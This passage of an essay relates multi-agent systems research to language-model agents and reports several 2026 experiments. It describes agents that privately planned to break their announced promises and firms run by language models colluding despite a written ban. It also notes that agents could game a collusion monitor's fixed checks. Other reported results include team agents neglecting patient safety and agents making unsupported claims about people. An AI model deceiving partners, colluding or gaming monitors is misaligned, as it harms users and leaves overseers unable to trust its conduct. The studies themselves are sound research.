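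Formal argumentation is now used differently, to work out what follows from the reasons a language model produces. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues show one way to do this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025). A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a starting strength. A fixed mathematical procedure then combines these into a verdict. Someone who disagrees can change an argument's strength or add a new argument, and the procedure recalculates the verdict. In the call-center system, by contrast, agents could dispute a position only with the cases they had stored.

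Evidence is harder to trust in the new approach because a language model can write a convincing reason for a repair that nobody has tried. Agents that argue in prose therefore need some way to check one another's facts. The call-center agents could manage without one because each domain-case recorded a repair that someone had made, and a single team had filled all the agents' records from real tickets.

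## Whether the methods carry over to language-model agents

By 2025, companies were using the term "agentic AI" to sell programs that ran on large language models and acted with little supervision. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (June 2025), Botti argued that these programs were agents in the sense his field had used since the 1990s. He thought that people who built them without reading the field's work would end up repeating it.

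### Botti's argument

In industry, "agentic AI" usually means software that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out on its own, and "multiagentic" sometimes means several such programs working together. Botti starts by comparing these descriptions with the properties on Wooldridge and Jennings's list, such as autonomy and initiative, and finds nothing new in them. For example, IBM illustrated agentic AI with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, and Botti considers this a multi-agent system.

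His larger worry is that developers who think the field is new may not look for older research and may repeat its mistakes. Most language-model agents write to one another in ordinary prose, which he accepts for prototypes. He expects builders of larger systems to need something like the agent languages of the 1990s, which gave each message an explicit purpose, such as asking or informing. For agents that share work, he recommends established methods of allocating tasks, voting and negotiating. He thinks open systems will also need common standards and agreement technologies.

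Botti sees "a leap in capability" in language models, which can take an instruction that nobody anticipated, split it into steps and write the code or text to carry them out. Many older agents could only choose from a fixed library of plans that programmers had written. He also wants his own field to change, for instance by using a language model as the planner in an older agent design.

Botti welcomes the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. He dates it to 2023, but Anthropic released it in November 2024. The protocol provides much less than two agents need to reach an agreement with each other.

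He has since repeated the appeal in Spanish in *Agentic AI y Multiagentic* (Botti, 2026), a chapter of Funcas' book on engineering responsible AI, *Ingeniería de la IA responsable*. In another paper, Botti argues that agentic AI keeps the old cycle of perception, decision and action and only reinterprets it through language.

### The dispute over the word

Botti claims that language-model agents are agents in the sense used in multi-agent systems research, and that the field's methods apply to building them. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because two systems can both fit the definition of an agent and still need different engineering methods.

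Some writers, including Sapkota and colleagues in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025), treat the new systems as a distinct kind. One reason, given in *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), is that traditional multi-agent systems follow pre-programmed rules and strict protocols, while agentic AI adapts to problems that nobody coded for. The difference is real, but it concerns how an agent makes decisions, which the old definition does not specify. Botti notes that an agent may run on hand-written rules, a learned policy or a language model.

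The European Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor have both defined agentic AI as several coordinated agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper about law, calls this "a categorical architectural error", because a single model that can run code and change a live database may act very autonomously without other agents. The older vocabulary avoids this problem because it has separate terms for an agent and a system of several agents.

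Botti is therefore mostly right about the terminology, though going back to "agent" would not make everything clear. His own field never settled what an agent is, and a similar complaint about current usage appears in the title of *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). His university, the Universitat Politècnica de València, also uses the new adjective, "agentiva" ("agentic"), in the title of a course starting in October 2026, *Introducción práctica a la inteligencia artificial agentiva*. The course also uses the terms "autonomous agents" and "multi-agent systems".

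### How much was ready to borrow

Botti writes that by 2010 the problems of coordinating several AI programs were "already actively studied and partially solved". Part of his evidence is the existence of the COST Action, which shows only that people studied them. In 2011 he, Sierra and Ossowski still listed major problems in every layer as open. Both statements can be true, but the open problems included much of what agents from different owners would need. A developer who took his advice would find good descriptions of the problems but fewer finished tools.

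In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025), Virginia and Frank Dignum of Umeå University compare ten concepts from agent research with current practice and find negotiation, argumentation, trust and reputation absent from agentic AI. They partly blame their own community, which "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

Dignum and Dignum also explain that older designs are hard to borrow from because they need components whose behavior a designer can specify and verify, and a language model is not such a component. It may book sensible flights to a conference one year, then the next year book a return flight on the last morning of the conference because that ticket is on sale. They suggest starting from a traditional agent, letting a language model handle particular steps and having the agent check each result. This would make the system more predictable, but the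 designer would again have to specify in advance what a correct result looks like, which is some of the work that language models had removed.

### Shared meaning

Language models help most with the bottom layer. The friends' agent can ask a hotel's agent how many beds a "double room" has and understand the answer, without anyone first matching two formal vocabularies.

Two agents can understand the same sentence and still disagree about what it asks for. In an example from Dignum and Dignum, a man wants to avoid a visitor, so his agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's agent can look it up. A helpful language model might instead ask the visitor and tell her who wants to know. The older agent languages had separate message types for asking an agent to look up an answer and asking it to find out from someone else.

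The same difficulty arises with statements of intent. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five language-model agents through six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. Some groups mixed models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Models differed in whether they treated announcements as binding, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

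Botti's proposal would allow a message to be labeled as a promise. Such a label could remove that misunderstanding, but it would not make the sender keep the promise.

### Keeping promises

In the same experiment, only the game's payoffs penalized an agent for breaking its word. Agents did so much more often in some games than in others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announcements in one game but broke 62% of them in another. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan.

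Agents sometimes left the whole group better off by breaking their announcements. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive dish. Meta's Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

An earlier study by largely the same team, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), reports that nine models departed from public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned those promises to the models, so by Paglieri's test the models had no commitment to break. *When Agents Lie* is better evidence because the agents chose their own announcements.

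Older theory suggests useful things to test in language-model agents. Theorists of commitment distinguish the agent that makes a promise from the creditor, who is owed the promise and can release the agent from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (2026) tested whether language models respect this distinction in a simulated workplace chat. Smaller models kept promises even after the creditor had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses the same theory to study a different failure, in which an agent promises something that its software gives it no way to do.

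Both papers support Botti's view that the old literature is worth reading. But their results mean that a builder cannot assume a language model already follows the rules in that literature.

### Contracts and reputation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several of the older remedies side by side. Six language models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. In the simplest, cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points, and then added one of these arrangements:

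- repetition, in which the same players meet again and remember what happened;
- reputation, in which players meet new partners and see their recent record;
- mediation, in which players may hand their decision to a third party whose rules they know;
- contracts, in which players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

The agents themselves drafted the contracts and the mediators' rules and voted on which to use. The scale below runs from 0%, the result if no agents cooperate, to 100%, the result if all of them do.

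| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The contract condition comes closest of all these experiments to the program's idea that agents first generate an agreement and then execute it, and it worked best. But the game made the payments, so no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. The friends' agent and the hotel's agent would need somebody else to make the payments for them.

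Reputation worked poorly, which is a problem for the top layer of the tower. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so a builder could not have chosen between them from theory alone. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use a partner's record better.

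Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the most successful models. Cooperation rose to almost 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell further without any such arrangement. This suggests that competition between models need not undermine cooperation if the arrangements reward cooperating.

### Rules that the software enforces

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the norms layer. It builds on electronic institutions and cites Botti's work on regulated systems. Two language models ran rival firms that could both make the same two products, and each product's price fell as they made more of it. Earlier research had found that such firms often divide the market, each taking one product, without exchanging messages.

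The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally a suspension.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44% of those with the written ban and 5.6% of those with enforcement. The ban made no reliable difference overall, and when OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. The reasoning behind the fines is the same as for the hotel's cancellation penalty.

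This is good evidence that penalties can influence language-model agents where a written norm does not. It is weaker evidence that the market became competitive, because the monitor and the final score used the same signs of market division, and the warnings included instructions to make both products. A firm might learn to pass the monitor's checks while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit fixed thresholds like theirs. The institution could also collect fines easily because it controlled the firms' profits.

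### Roles in a team

Two other 2026 experiments examined how to organize language-model agents. Both are relevant to the organizations layer of Botti's program, but neither tests the program directly, because the teams used no formal negotiation protocol, argumentation system or reputation scores.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

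With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A builder therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from its model's capability.

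In the sepsis task, much of the gap came from agents treating safety as someone else's job. Team members were less likely to test the complete system, and less likely to fix a problem outside their own part. The researchers tried several remedies. Pooled across models, these were the gains in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
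|---|---|
| Group chat | 12 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One agent with authority over safety | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either. Combining a specification with a safety lead was the most dependable remedy on both software tasks.

Research on agent organizations would suggest an explicit role with authority. But Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from social science, including studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. This could be a case of the reinvention that Botti complains about, or a sign that builders can find such remedies without agreement technologies. None of these experiments settles the question, because none gives the same task to a team that uses the older methods and to one whose builders started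 afresh.

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the harder case in which each agent works for a different person. It compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. In one setting, the agents of up to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another and 7% for those that could not.

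Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages. In group orders and bookings, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out without having read it. According to an AI judge, agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. This is a serious weakness if agents are to settle disputes by argument.

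Enforcing a simple rule in the booking software, the basic method of an electronic institution, worked well. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 bookings unchanged, 45% honored the request. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% did. Giving one agent sole control of checkout barely helped.

Written instructions were enough in the clinic, where they raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. They probably worked there and not in the collusion experiment because following them meant each agent did more for its own patient, while obeying the ban meant each firm gave up profit.

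A lead also helped with the shared computing budget. Teams whose lead ranked jobs by value beat the coordinator with four or eight users, though not with sixteen. But somebody has to appoint the lead, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may not have one. Agents with different owners would have to agree on a lead themselves, and Botti and his co-authors left open, among other problems, how agents could set up an organization while running.
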